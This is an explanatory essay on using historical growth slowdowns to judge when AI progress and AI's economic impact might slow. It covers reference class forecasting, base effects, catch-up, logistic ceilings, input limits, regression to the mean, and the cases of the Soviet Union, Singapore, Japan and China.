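# Past growth slowdowns as a guide to when AI progress and AI's economic impact will slow

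## Why growth rates fall, and how past cases are used to predict it

A growth slowdown is a fall in the rate at which something grows, such as a national economy, a company's sales or the speed of computer chips. Nearly everything that grows fast slows down, and forecasters now ask when artificial intelligence will, since several measures of it are growing severalfold a year. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, cites 2023 figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010, and the training datasets about 2.9-fold. At 4.2-fold a year, computing power doubles in under six months and grows about 1,300-fold in five years.

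No national economy has grown at close to that rate. But the Soviet Union and Japan once grew fast enough that serious observers expected them to overtake the United States, and neither did. Solar power, by contrast, kept growing through years of forecasts that it was about to level off. To judge what, if anything, such cases imply about AI, a forecaster has to decide which ones resemble AI closely enough to count. The forecaster also has to find out why growth slowed in them, because a cause that slowed Japan may be absent in AI.

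### Forecasting from similar cases

The method of predicting from past cases comes from the psychology of judgment. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" evidence, which concerns the case at hand, from "distributional" evidence, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author are singular evidence, and the usual sales of novels are distributional evidence. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people tend to rely on singular evidence even when they have little of it, and that this is why plans overrun. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at estimating that chance by intuition.

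Later writers call a forecast based on the details of the case the inside view, and a forecast based on the outcomes of similar cases the outside view. The set of similar cases is the reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story of Kahneman's about a team he belonged to that was writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert, for the first time, how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He answered that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

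Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. The forecaster then works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it, without trying to predict particular events. Flyvbjerg had reason to distrust the usual methods, since rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than their planners forecast, and seventy years of data showed no improvement. The British government adopted the procedure for large transport projects in 2004.

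*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found the method's results favourable on the whole. But in one of the studies the review covers, the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were very similar to the new one. In another, on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad dams and some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

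These tests also come from construction, where forecasters have dozens or hundreds of finished projects to draw on. Kahneman and Tversky warned that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data on the distribution of outcomes. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both problems apply to AI. Kahneman and Tversky answered the complaint that their method almost never predicts an exceptional outcome by arguing that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the exceptions will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but a weaker one for someone who has a single case to judge and for whom missing an exception would be far worse than a false alarm.

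A forecast based on past cases also depends on which class of cases is used. Any one case belongs to many classes with different averages, and nothing in the data determines which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects the main interpretations of probability generally, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. The choice can change a forecast considerably. Cantarelli and colleagues list average cost overruns of 40% for rail, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. A computerised railway signalling system is both a rail project and an IT project, so its expected overrun could be 40% or 73%, depending on the class chosen.

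Narrowing the class until only close matches remain does not avoid this problem. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer matches, which made the results less reliable. They also mention fusion power plants, which nobody has built yet. The proposal there is to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity, so someone has to decide that those are the similarities that matter.

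AI is closer to a fusion plant than to a railway in that it has no obvious set of past cases to compare it with. It can be grouped with general-purpose technologies such as the computer, with the products of a few very fast-growing companies, or with programs that learn to do what people do, such as chess engines. CeSIA suggests comparisons including the industrial revolution, biological evolution and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and describes a rule of thumb of averaging three to five historical examples. Averaging does not help much, because the forecaster still has to choose the examples.

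Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial remedy, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two different technologies are hard to compare in dollars, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets are easier to compare, because both overruns come from the same planning habits. People who compare an economy, a chip and an AI company in per cent per year are using the same approach. It works only if the percentage means the same thing in each case, and for some measures of AI it does not.

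### Five causes of a falling growth rate

A reference class gives an average outcome but doesn't explain it, and some of the critics in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues object to this. The objection has merit for growth, because at least five separate mechanisms can lower a growth rate, and several may affect a country or an industry at once. A forecaster who wants to apply a past slowdown to a new case needs to know which mechanisms caused it.

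The simplest reason growth rates fall is arithmetic. If a total starts at 100 and rises by 10 every year, it grows by 10% in the first year but by only 5.3% in the tenth, when the 10 is added to 190. This is a base effect, in which the percentage growth rate falls because yearly additions do not grow in proportion to the total. A fixed addition *a* to a total *Y* gives growth of *a*/*Y*, which shrinks as *Y* rises. Growth also slows when the additions rise too slowly. If they are 10, 11, 12 and so on, growth in the tenth year is 8.4%. Exponential growth has no base effect because the additions grow as fast as the total. To keep growing by 10% a year from 100, the total must rise by 23.6 in the tenth year.

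A larger base is a reason to expect slower growth only if there is also a reason why additions will not keep pace with it. When additions do keep pace, it is usually because the total helps to produce them, as when a company spends its revenue on winning more customers. When additions come from something outside the total, such as a factory with a fixed yearly output, the growth rate falls from the start.

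Official statisticians use "base effect" in a narrower sense. The European Central Bank (ECB 2013) defines it as a change in a yearly growth rate caused by an atypical movement twelve months earlier. Fitzner (2021), in *Beware Base Effects*, gives the example of British fuel prices in the pandemic, which took 0.30 percentage points off annual inflation in April 2020 and added 0.28 points in April 2021, a swing of 0.58 points. He expected such distortions to disappear from the figures within months. The Indian Economic Service's *Base Effect* uses the term in a sense closer to the arithmetic one, in which a similar absolute rise in prices produces a lower inflation rate on a higher base. If a strike halves a company's sales for one quarter and sales then return to normal, the company will report 100% growth for the same quarter a year later. That distortion then disappears, whereas the fall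 from 10% to 5.3% never reverses while the additions stay at 10.

Catch-up growth comes from adopting what leaders already know or use, and it slows as the gap to them closes. A simple formula for it is

growth = frontier growth + speed × ln(frontier ÷ own level)

where the frontier is the most advanced level anyone has reached, ln is the natural logarithm, and the speed measures how quickly a follower absorbs what the leader has. Suppose that the frontier grows 2% a year and the speed is 0.03. An economy at one eighth of the frontier then grows 8.2% a year. At one half it grows 4.1%, and once level with the leader it grows 2%, like the leader. Nothing has gone wrong on the way. The follower may work and invest as hard as ever, but there is less left to copy. With these numbers the journey from one eighth to one half takes about 37 years.

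Of the five causes, this may be the easiest to forecast, because the gap can often be measured in advance. But at the frontier the logarithm is zero, and the formula can't predict how fast the frontier itself will move. A slowdown that came from catching up is therefore poor evidence about when a leader will slow. It is debatable whether the best AI systems count as leaders, because they learn largely from text that people wrote and so could be seen as catching up to human knowledge.

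Some quantities have a ceiling: the share of households with a telephone cannot pass 100%. The standard model is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve also called a sigmoid, on which the growth rate is

growth = *r* × (1 − *Y*/*K*)

with *Y* the present level, *K* the ceiling and *r* the growth rate at the very beginning. Take *r* as 40% and the ceiling as 1,000. Growth is 39.6% when the level is 10, 36% at 100, 20% at 500 and 4% at 900. Halfway to the ceiling lies the inflection point, where yearly additions stop rising and begin to fall, and by then the percentage rate has already halved. Somebody who watches additions will therefore notice the slowdown much later than somebody who watches percentages.

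Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. At a level of 10, growth is 39.6% if the ceiling is 1,000 and 40.0% if it is 100,000, a difference too small to detect in any ordinary data set. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post on an online forum, explains that a logistic curve has three parameters, so three perfect observations would fix it completely, but small errors in the observations leave all three parameters very uncertain. Enough data can distinguish curves with different ceilings, provided that the errors are independent.

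People still argue over whether to draw exponentials or S-curves. *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that exponential charts leave out the slowdown that everyone knows must come. Commenters answered that an exponential is a local approximation, like the rule that a spring's force is proportional to its stretch, which people still use for small stretches even though springs eventually break. One added that people who draw an S-curve tend to put the present at the halfway point when it may be at 1%. The poster reasonably replied that an investor who declines to forecast a crash still loses money in it. But the commenters have the stronger argument about prediction. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also argues that knowing growth will eventually slow doesn't tell us when. Predicting the date requires evidence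 about the ceiling from outside the curve, such as a count of households or a law of physics.

Growth can also run on inputs that cannot keep growing. Economists split the growth of output into parts:

output growth = capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. If capital's share of income is 0.4 and the stock of machines and buildings grows 10% a year, capital contributes 4 percentage points to output growth. Suppose a country invests 30% of its output every year and 5% of its capital wears out annually. When the capital stock equals two years' output, it grows 10% a year (30 ÷ 2 − 5). When it equals three years' output, it grows 5% (30 ÷ 3 − 5), and capital's contribution falls from 4 points to 2, even though the country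 still invests the same share of output. To restore the old rate, it would have to invest 45% of its output. It can make an increase like that once or twice, but the share cannot exceed 100%, and some output has to be consumed.

The same reasoning applies to the computing power behind AI. In the figures that CeSIA cites, it grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, of which better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1.35. The remaining factor of about 3.1 comes from more chips, longer training runs or fuller use of the chips, and most of that costs money. Spending that begins at 0.1% of a country's output and doubles every year would exceed the country's entire output in ten years if the economy didn't grow. Some forecasts include a spending limit. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of when AI would transform the economy, which CeSIA summarises, capped what anyone would spend on training at 1% of the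 largest country's output. When an input reaches its limit, growth slows to whatever rate the remaining sources, such as better algorithms, can sustain by themselves.

Regression to the mean is the odd one out, because it needs nothing to happen to the thing that is growing. It is the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by one closer to the average. Any exceptional result usually owes something to luck, and luck does not repeat on demand. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of firms that did exceptionally well last year, which on average do somewhat less well this year. They also give a correction:

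forecast = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but such books sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky estimate the correlation as roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

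The same method can be applied to growth, with last decade's rate in place of the editor's hunch. Suppose countries average 3% growth a year and the correlation between one decade and the next is 0.4 (both invented figures). We should then expect a country that grew 8% a year in the last decade to grow 5% a year in the next. The correction is largest for cases chosen because they were growing fast, and AI is certainly one of those. How much to lower a forecast for AI depends on the correlation, which is high for long, steady trends and low for single good years. It also depends on the average, which raises the reference class problem again, because a technology compared with other digital technologies regresses towards a much higher rate than one compared with national economies.

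### Which numbers have a growth rate

All this assumes that percentage growth rates are meaningful, which they are only on a scale with a true zero, a point at which there is none of the thing being measured. Celsius has no true zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. Money does have a true zero, so twenty dollars is twice ten dollars even when both are converted to another currency.

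Percentage growth is meaningful for some of the main measures used in arguments about AI, but not for others. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best-known estimates come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, so growth in the horizon can be given as a percentage or as a doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Growth of 4.2-fold a year, for example, is a doubling time of about 5.8 months. A model with double the horizon is not necessarily twice as useful.

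AI companies' income is usually measured by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. Dollars have a true zero, so growth rates and base effects are both meaningful here. But a fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it has earned in a year. If monthly revenue doubles at a steady pace over twelve months, the run rate at the end is about a third higher than the revenue for those twelve months, so comparing one company's run rate with another's annual sales is a mistake.

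The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for each model, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and has no natural zero. Suppose such a score rises by 15 points every year. Going from 120 to 135 is growth of 12.5%, and going from 165 to 180 three years later is growth of 9.1%, which looks like a mild slowdown. Subtracting 100 from every score doesn't change how the models compare, but the same two steps become growth of 75% and 23%, which looks like a much steeper slowdown. The yearly gain is 15 points throughout, so the apparent slowdown comes entirely from the choice of zero.

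Chess ratings behave the same way. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, whether the two are rated 1500 and 1600 or 2800 and 2900, even though the lead is 6.7% of the lower rating in the first pair and 3.6% in the second. Every further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so if a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A fall in the percentage growth of capability can therefore be an artefact of measuring capability with a rating or an index score. On such scales, a slowdown means fewer points gained per year.

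## The Soviet Union and Japan: economies once expected to overtake the United States

Percentage growth is a fair measure of national output, though not of a chess rating, so the growth records of whole economies can be compared. In the 1950s observers expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States, and from the 1960s to the 1980s they expected the same of Japan. The Soviet Union slowed while it was still far poorer than the United States, whereas Japan slowed as it drew close, so a forecaster can't treat them as examples of the same kind of slowdown.

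### Soviet growth and the overtaking date

Western economists distrusted Soviet statistics and rebuilt the totals from counts of physical goods. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, surveyed the results, and Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, sets them out as average growth in per cent a year:

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | All inputs | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
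| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

"All inputs" includes land, and "productivity" means total factor productivity. The table leaves out the 1940s because of the war. The figures for the 1930s are the least reliable, because relative prices changed so much during industrialisation. Ofer cites growth estimates for 1928–37 of 11.4% a year at 1928 prices and 4.9% at 1937 prices.

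In the 1961 edition of his best-selling economics textbook, Paul Samuelson used this growth to project when Soviet output would overtake American output. *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, a 2010 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reports that he put Soviet output at about half of American output and projected that it would move ahead as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. On his chart, as described by the blog Cafe Hayek (2006), even the lowest Soviet growth rate was above the highest American one. Despite the range of dates, the chart included no scenario in which the United States stayed ahead.

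For Soviet output to rise from half of American output in 1960 to parity in 1984, Soviet growth had to exceed American growth by about 2.9 percentage points a year, or by 1.9 points for parity in 1997. According to *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), Soviet output grew 5.7% a year in the 1950s, and American output grew 2.8% a year in President Eisenhower's second term. The difference is also 2.9 points, so the 1984 date amounts to an extrapolation of the late 1950s. In the four years after Eisenhower left office, American growth doubled to 5.7% and the difference disappeared.

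Professional analysts of the Soviet economy noticed the slowdown quickly. In 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned Congress that Soviet industry, growing at 8 or 9% a year, would come dangerously close to America's by 1970. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests. In 1966 the agency's leading expert on the Soviet economy called the slowdown a well-known story, although another specialist admitted that its suddenness had surprised him.

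Textbooks took much longer to reflect the Soviet slowdown. Samuelson's 1961 edition put the earliest date for the Soviet Union to overtake the United States 23 years away, and his 1980 edition still put it 22 years away, with a range of 2002 to 2012. Campbell McConnell's textbook showed Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and growing two to three times as fast, yet in 1990 it still showed Soviet output at half. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, blame this partly on a model that assumed every economy used its resources efficiently, which implied that a country that invested more would grow faster. According to Marginal Revolution, two textbooks that were more left-wing avoided the mistake because they relied less on simple models and more on how Soviet institutions worked.

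The Soviet Union gained on the United States for decades. Ofer puts its output at about a quarter of America's in 1928, 40% in 1955, 50% in 1965 and 60% in 1977. In 1984 the CIA estimated that the ratio had slipped from 58% in 1975 to 55%. Soviet income per head remained far below the American level, though estimates of it differ more. Ofer puts it at 52% of the American level in 1975, while the encyclopedia entry *Economic Growth, Soviet* gives about 30% in 1990.

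### Why Soviet growth fell

Growth accounting estimates how much of output growth comes from growth in inputs and attributes the rest to productivity. For a rough version of the Soviet calculation, we can ignore land and give capital a weight of one third and labour two thirds. In the 1960s capital grew 8.0% a year, contributing 2.7 percentage points of growth, and labour grew 1.7%, contributing 1.1 points. Output grew 5.2%, which leaves 1.4 points for productivity. In 1980–85 capital contributed 2.1 points and labour 0.5, but output grew only 2.0%, so productivity must have fallen by 0.6% a year.

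By this estimate, the collapse in productivity growth accounts for about 2 points of the 3.2-point fall in economic growth. Many specialists drew that conclusion and blamed central planning, which rewarded managers for meeting output targets and penalised them for stopping production to install something new. Allen objects that the incentives hadn't changed around 1970, when productivity growth stopped.

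The calculation also assumes that capital keeps the same weight no matter how much of it there is. The economist Martin Weitzman questioned this in 1970, and *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) took up his argument with later data. The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. When wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms that minimise costs will raise capital per worker by about 10% if the elasticity is 1, but by only about 4% if it is 0.4. If the elasticity is zero, machines can't replace workers at all, so a second tractor is useless without a second driver.

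With an elasticity of 1, capital's weight *w* in the growth formula stays constant. Otherwise it follows

*w* ÷ (1 − *w*) = constant × (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/*σ*)

where *σ* is the elasticity. At 0.4, the value Weitzman found and Easterly and Fischer confirmed, the exponent is −1.5. Say that capital starts with a weight of one half and grows 8% a year, which adds 4 points to output growth. Once capital per worker has doubled, its weight is 0.26 and the same 8% adds 2.1 points. Once it has quadrupled, the weight is 0.11 and the 8% adds only 0.9. On the growth rates in the table, Soviet capital per worker quadrupled between 1950 and 1970.

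Easterly and Fischer concluded that Soviet productivity grew at a roughly constant rate from 1950 to 1987, and that economic growth fell because each additional machine added less output than the last. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a statistical error that substantially changed their results. Easterly and Fischer acknowledged the error in *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), but reported that they still found a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor when they used a modified model.

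Allen accepts that capital was producing little, but he thinks this was because planners wasted investment, not because the elasticity was low. During the 1960s they began to spend less on new factories and more on refitting old ones, and they poured investment into Siberia as the mines and oil fields further west ran down. Between 1975 and 1985 the capital stock of the iron and steel industry grew 55% and its workforce 9%, yet its output grew only 10%. In the statistics, such waste looks the same as an inability to replace workers with machines. Allen also suspects that the arms race slowed productivity growth by drawing researchers and engineers away from civilian industry. If it caused the whole fall in productivity growth, the economy would have grown about 4% a year in the early 1980s without it, instead of 2%.

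Harrison (1998) instead attributes the fast growth into the 1960s to recovery from the war, which faded as the recovery was completed. He finds no clear break in productivity until the 1970s.

The aggregate figures don't show which account is right, but in each account capital alone could not keep growth going after about 1970. Until then, the Soviet Union could staff new factories with underemployed peasants. Allen cites figures showing that the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 4.9% in 1970 and 12.2% in 1985, so new plant increasingly had no one to run it. A rising investment share could not make up the difference indefinitely, because household and communal consumption had already fallen from 73% of Soviet output in 1928 to 55% in 1980, by Ofer's figures.

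The end of catch-up growth does not explain the Soviet slowdown. In the earlier numerical example of catch-up, a country at half the leader's income grows 4.1% a year. Soviet output per head was at most half the American level in the early 1980s, yet it grew only 1.1% a year. The Soviet Union still had plenty to copy, though Ofer thinks that borrowing Western technology had become harder.

### Singapore as a test

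Krugman (1994) used the Soviet slowdown to forecast one in East Asia. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* opens with a fable about fast-growing Eastern economies that had impressed and frightened the West, which turn out to be the Soviet Union and its satellites. Krugman argued that Singapore and its neighbours had also grown mainly by adding workers and machines, and that they would slow for the same reason.

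The evidence came largely from growth accounting by the economist Alwyn Young. The National Interest's *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?* gives the estimates of annual productivity growth in the debate: close to zero in Singapore, 1.7% in South Korea, 2.1% in Taiwan and 2.3% in Hong Kong. By the essay's figures, investment in Singapore rose from 11% of output to more than 40% between 1966 and 1990, and the employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51%, so it could not double again.

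Not everyone accepted the estimate for Singapore. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh checked it in 2002 with a different version of growth accounting, which uses the prices of inputs instead of their quantities:

productivity growth = capital's share × growth in the return on capital + labour's share × growth in wages

If a country accumulates capital without becoming more productive, the return on capital should fall enough to offset the rise in wages. Suppose labor and capital each receive half of national income, and wages rise 4% a year. Productivity growth is zero if the return on capital falls 4% a year, but 2% if the return holds steady. Hsieh found that the return in Singapore had held roughly steady, which implied that productivity grew over two percentage points a year faster than estimates based on quantities of output, capital and labor had shown. If he is right, the national accounts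 probably overstated how much capital Singapore had accumulated.

Easterly and Fischer's results weaken the comparison in another way. They point out that capital also grew faster than output in Japan and South Korea, so this can't be what set the Soviet Union apart. They attribute the difference to how poorly Soviet capital substituted for labour. Soviet productivity growth of about 1.6% a year in the 1950s was also close to the South Korean figure and well above Young's estimate for Singapore. Anyone who judged by productivity growth alone would have expected Singapore to do worse than the Soviet Union.

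Singapore did much better. Its output roughly tripled between 1994 and 2014, growing 5 to 6% a year on average, compared with 8% or more before. Some of this growth still came from added inputs, because the population rose from about 3.4 million to 5.5 million, largely through immigration, but output per head also grew about 3% a year. In the following decade, total growth averaged about 3%. Singapore's income per head is now well above America's after adjustment for prices. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011), in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, found that Singapore slowed at an unusually high income, and they suspect that its openness to trade helped.

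Krugman's readers disagree about what he forecast, and therefore about how accurate he was. According to FEE's *How Real Is the Asian Economic Miracle?* (1998), he predicted that growth would continue at a slower pace, and it did. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, interprets him as saying that East Asia would not catch up with the West and overtake it, which was wrong for Singapore. The survey *Krugman and Young revisited* says he expected stagnation to bring down political institutions, as it had in the Soviet Union, but neither happened in Singapore. The Soviet case correctly suggested that Singapore's growth would slow, but it was a poor guide to how much.

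### Japan's two slowdowns

Japan and the Soviet Union both relied on heavy investment, but Japan grew much faster. Allen compares the two countries from 1950, when income per head was $2,834 in the Soviet Union and $1,873 in Japan. Both then raised investment steeply, from 22% to 35% of output in the Soviet Union and from 17% to 38% in Japan. By 1989, income per head was $7,078 in the Soviet Union and $17,757 in Japan. One difference was in steel, where Japan built nine large new mills on the coast while Soviet planners put much of their money into refitting old ones.

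Japanese output grew close to 10% a year until about 1970. Eichengreen and colleagues compare average growth in output per head in the seven years before and after each possible turning point, and find two slowdowns. Growth fell by 6.6 percentage points around 1970 and by a further 3.5 around 1992. The total fall was the largest of any country in their data.

At the peak of Japan's growth, the American futurist Herman Kahn thought that Japan's output might match America's by about the end of the century (*The Emerging Japanese Superstate*, 1970). In 1970 it was roughly a third of America's. With Japan growing 10% a year and the United States 4%, Japan would have caught up in about twenty years.

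But Japan had only half as many people as the United States, so to match American total output it would have had to become twice as rich per head. Catch-up growth could not have taken it that far, because on the way Japan would have become the richest large country in the world, with no richer one left to copy. Kahn's forecast therefore required a second source of growth to take over when catching up ended. The Soviet Union had more people than the United States, so it could have overtaken America in total output while remaining poorer per head.

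The sociologist Ezra Vogel published *Japan as Number One* in 1979, after the first slowdown. He mainly argued that Americans should learn from Japanese schools, companies and government. The book is harder to judge as a forecast because he gave no date for overtaking, but its title came to stand for a common expectation. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, recall a widespread view, until the end of the 1980s, that Japan would keep outcompeting the world. They list it with Samuelson's Soviet forecast among the great errors of extrapolation.

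Catching up explains a good part of Japan's slowdown around 1970. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per head rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two thirds in 1970. With the same illustrative numbers as before (a frontier growing 2% a year and a speed of 0.03), growth should fall from 6.8% to 3.2% as the gap narrows by that much. The formula correctly gives a slowdown, but a gradual one of 3.6 percentage points over twenty years, whereas Japan's growth fell by 6.6 points from one seven-year period to the next. The later period includes the oil shock of 1973, and several European countries also slowed in the early 1970s. A forecaster who knew the size of the gap could have predicted that Japan would slow, but probably not how abruptly.

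The slowdown of 1992 is harder to attribute to the narrowing gap with the United States. Japan had reached about 85% of the American level by then, and in the formula, rising from two thirds to 85% lowers growth by only about 0.7 percentage points. More importantly, catching up can lower a follower's growth to the leader's rate but not below it, yet Japanese output per head grew less than 1% a year for the rest of the 1990s, while American output per head grew about 2% or more.

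A financial collapse had occurred in between. Share prices in Tokyo peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost about 60% by the summer of 1992, and land prices fell after them. Companies that had borrowed against land and shares used their income to repay debt instead of investing, and weakened banks kept lending to firms that could not recover. The boom had also raised growth in the late 1980s above what the economy could sustain, so part of the 3.5 points came from the end of the boom.

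Ageing contributed less at first. Japan's working-age population peaked in 1995 at about 87 million, while the total population kept growing until around 2008. A smaller working-age share means less output per head. By a rough calculation from the population figures, this reduced growth in output per head by about half a percentage point a year in the 1990s, and the effect grew later.

The warning signs in the two countries were therefore different. In the Soviet Union, they were the growing number of unfilled jobs and the shrinking return on each new machine, both visible by 1970, while income was still far below the American level. In Japan, the narrowing income gap with the United States was a sign of slower growth two decades in advance, but not of the crash, so a forecast that fully accounted for the end of catch-up would still have been too optimistic about the 1990s.

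## China and the statistics of slowdowns across countries

People remember the Soviet Union and Japan partly because the forecasts about them were so wrong, so a more reliable reference class would include every country that grew fast. Two groups of economists built such classes in the early 2010s, both with China in mind. China's output per person was then growing by about 9% a year, and enough time has now passed to check their forecasts against its actual growth.

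### Looking for the income at which growth slows

Eichengreen and colleagues studied how rich countries were when their growth slowed. They counted a year as a slowdown if it met three conditions. Output per person had grown by an average of at least 3.5% a year over the previous seven years. Average growth over the next seven years was at least 2 percentage points lower. And output per person was above $10,000, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, which ruled out crises in countries that had not yet developed.

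Countries often meet the conditions for a slowdown in several consecutive years. Greece met them in every year from 1969 to 1978, so the economists used a statistical test for breaks in a series to pick one year, 1973. They then compared the slowdown cases with all the countries that had no slowdown in the same year, including those that never had one. They needed this comparison to tell whether slowdowns were more common at some income levels than at others.

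Excluding oil exporters, growth slowed from 5.6% a year to 2.1%, at an average income of $16,740. Total factor productivity accounted for about 85% of the fall, as its contribution to growth dropped from 3.04 percentage points to 0.09. Capital's contribution fell only from 2.40 points to 1.79, and labour's hardly changed. Eichengreen and colleagues' explanation is that a country at this stage has already moved its spare farm workers into industry and gains less from importing foreign technology.

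The $16,740 figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages only cases above $10,000. Lowering the cutoff to $7,500 adds 15 cases and reduces the average to $15,092. The individual cases also vary widely; Japan, for example, appears twice, at $13,856 in 1970 and $27,250 in 1992.

Two years later, Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013) repeated the exercise in *Growth Slowdowns Redux* with a newer edition of the same data set, the Penn World Table, which ran to 2010 instead of 2007. They now found two thresholds instead of one, with slowdowns clustering at $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000, and concluded that growth may slow in steps. Part of the change came from new dates for old cases. The break test had dated South Korea's slowdown to 1997, at an income of about $17,800, but on the revised data it gave 1989, at $10,570. The 1990s slowdowns in Chile, Malaysia and Uruguay no longer appeared.

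Eichengreen and colleagues also reversed their finding on investment. In 2011 they had some evidence that slowdowns were less likely where investment was exceptionally high, which they counted in China's favour. In 2013 they found that high investment made a slowdown more likely. Two findings relevant to China appeared in both papers: slowdowns were more likely in countries that held their currencies down and in countries that had been growing unusually fast.

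The 2011 paper gave more than one date for when China might slow. In its data, Chinese income was $8,511 in 2007 and would pass the threshold in 2015 if it grew 9.3% a year, or in 2017 if it grew 7%. But slowdowns also tended to come when a country reached 58% of the leading country's income, and China would not reach that level until 2021 to 2023, even at 9.3% a year. Eichengreen and colleagues also put Chinese values into three of their equations, which gave slowdown probabilities of 71%, 73% and 77%.

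### Regression to the mean, and the middle-income trap

Pritchett and Summers measured how well growth in one decade predicts growth in the next, across as many as 142 fast- and slow-growing countries. The correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36. This gives an R-squared of 0.06 to 0.13, meaning that growth in one decade accounts for about 6% to 13% of the variation between countries in the next decade's growth. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was roughly zero.

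The finding is hard to reconcile with many theories of growth. Geography, culture and institutions change slowly, so if they determined how fast a country grows, growth rates would persist. Pritchett and Summers suggest that these factors influence how rich a country is more than how fast it grows over a decade or two.

Their simplest equation, fitted to the 1990s and 2000s, is

growth in the next decade = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth in the last decade

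For a country whose output per person has grown 9% a year, the equation forecasts growth of 2.3 + 1.8 = 4.1% a year. For a country that has grown 2.9% a year, it forecasts 2.9% again, and it pulls every other country's forecast towards that rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same correction for forecasts of book sales, but here the correlation is estimated from data. A second version, which allows for poorer countries having grown faster, forecasts growth of 5.0% a year for China in 2013–23 and 3.3% a year in the following decade.

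Pritchett and Summers found that growth persisted more in countries growing faster than average, with a coefficient of 0.44 instead of 0.205. This partly supports the objection that booms last and only slumps revert, but the higher coefficient still implies growth of only about 5% for China. In samples that left out China and India, growth persisted less in large countries than in small ones, which is evidence against the objection that China's growth should be steadier because it averages over many provinces.

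Extrapolation works for some countries. Projecting Denmark's income per person from 1910 to 2010 at its growth rate of the time, 1.9% a year, gives a figure that is off by about $300 in $23,500. But 1.9% is close to the world average, so assuming regression to the mean gives much the same answer. The two methods differ only for countries whose growth is far from the average, where the gap can be large. For China and India together, the projected gain in yearly output by 2033 was $56 trillion if growth continued at the same rate and about $14 trillion if it regressed to the mean in the usual way.

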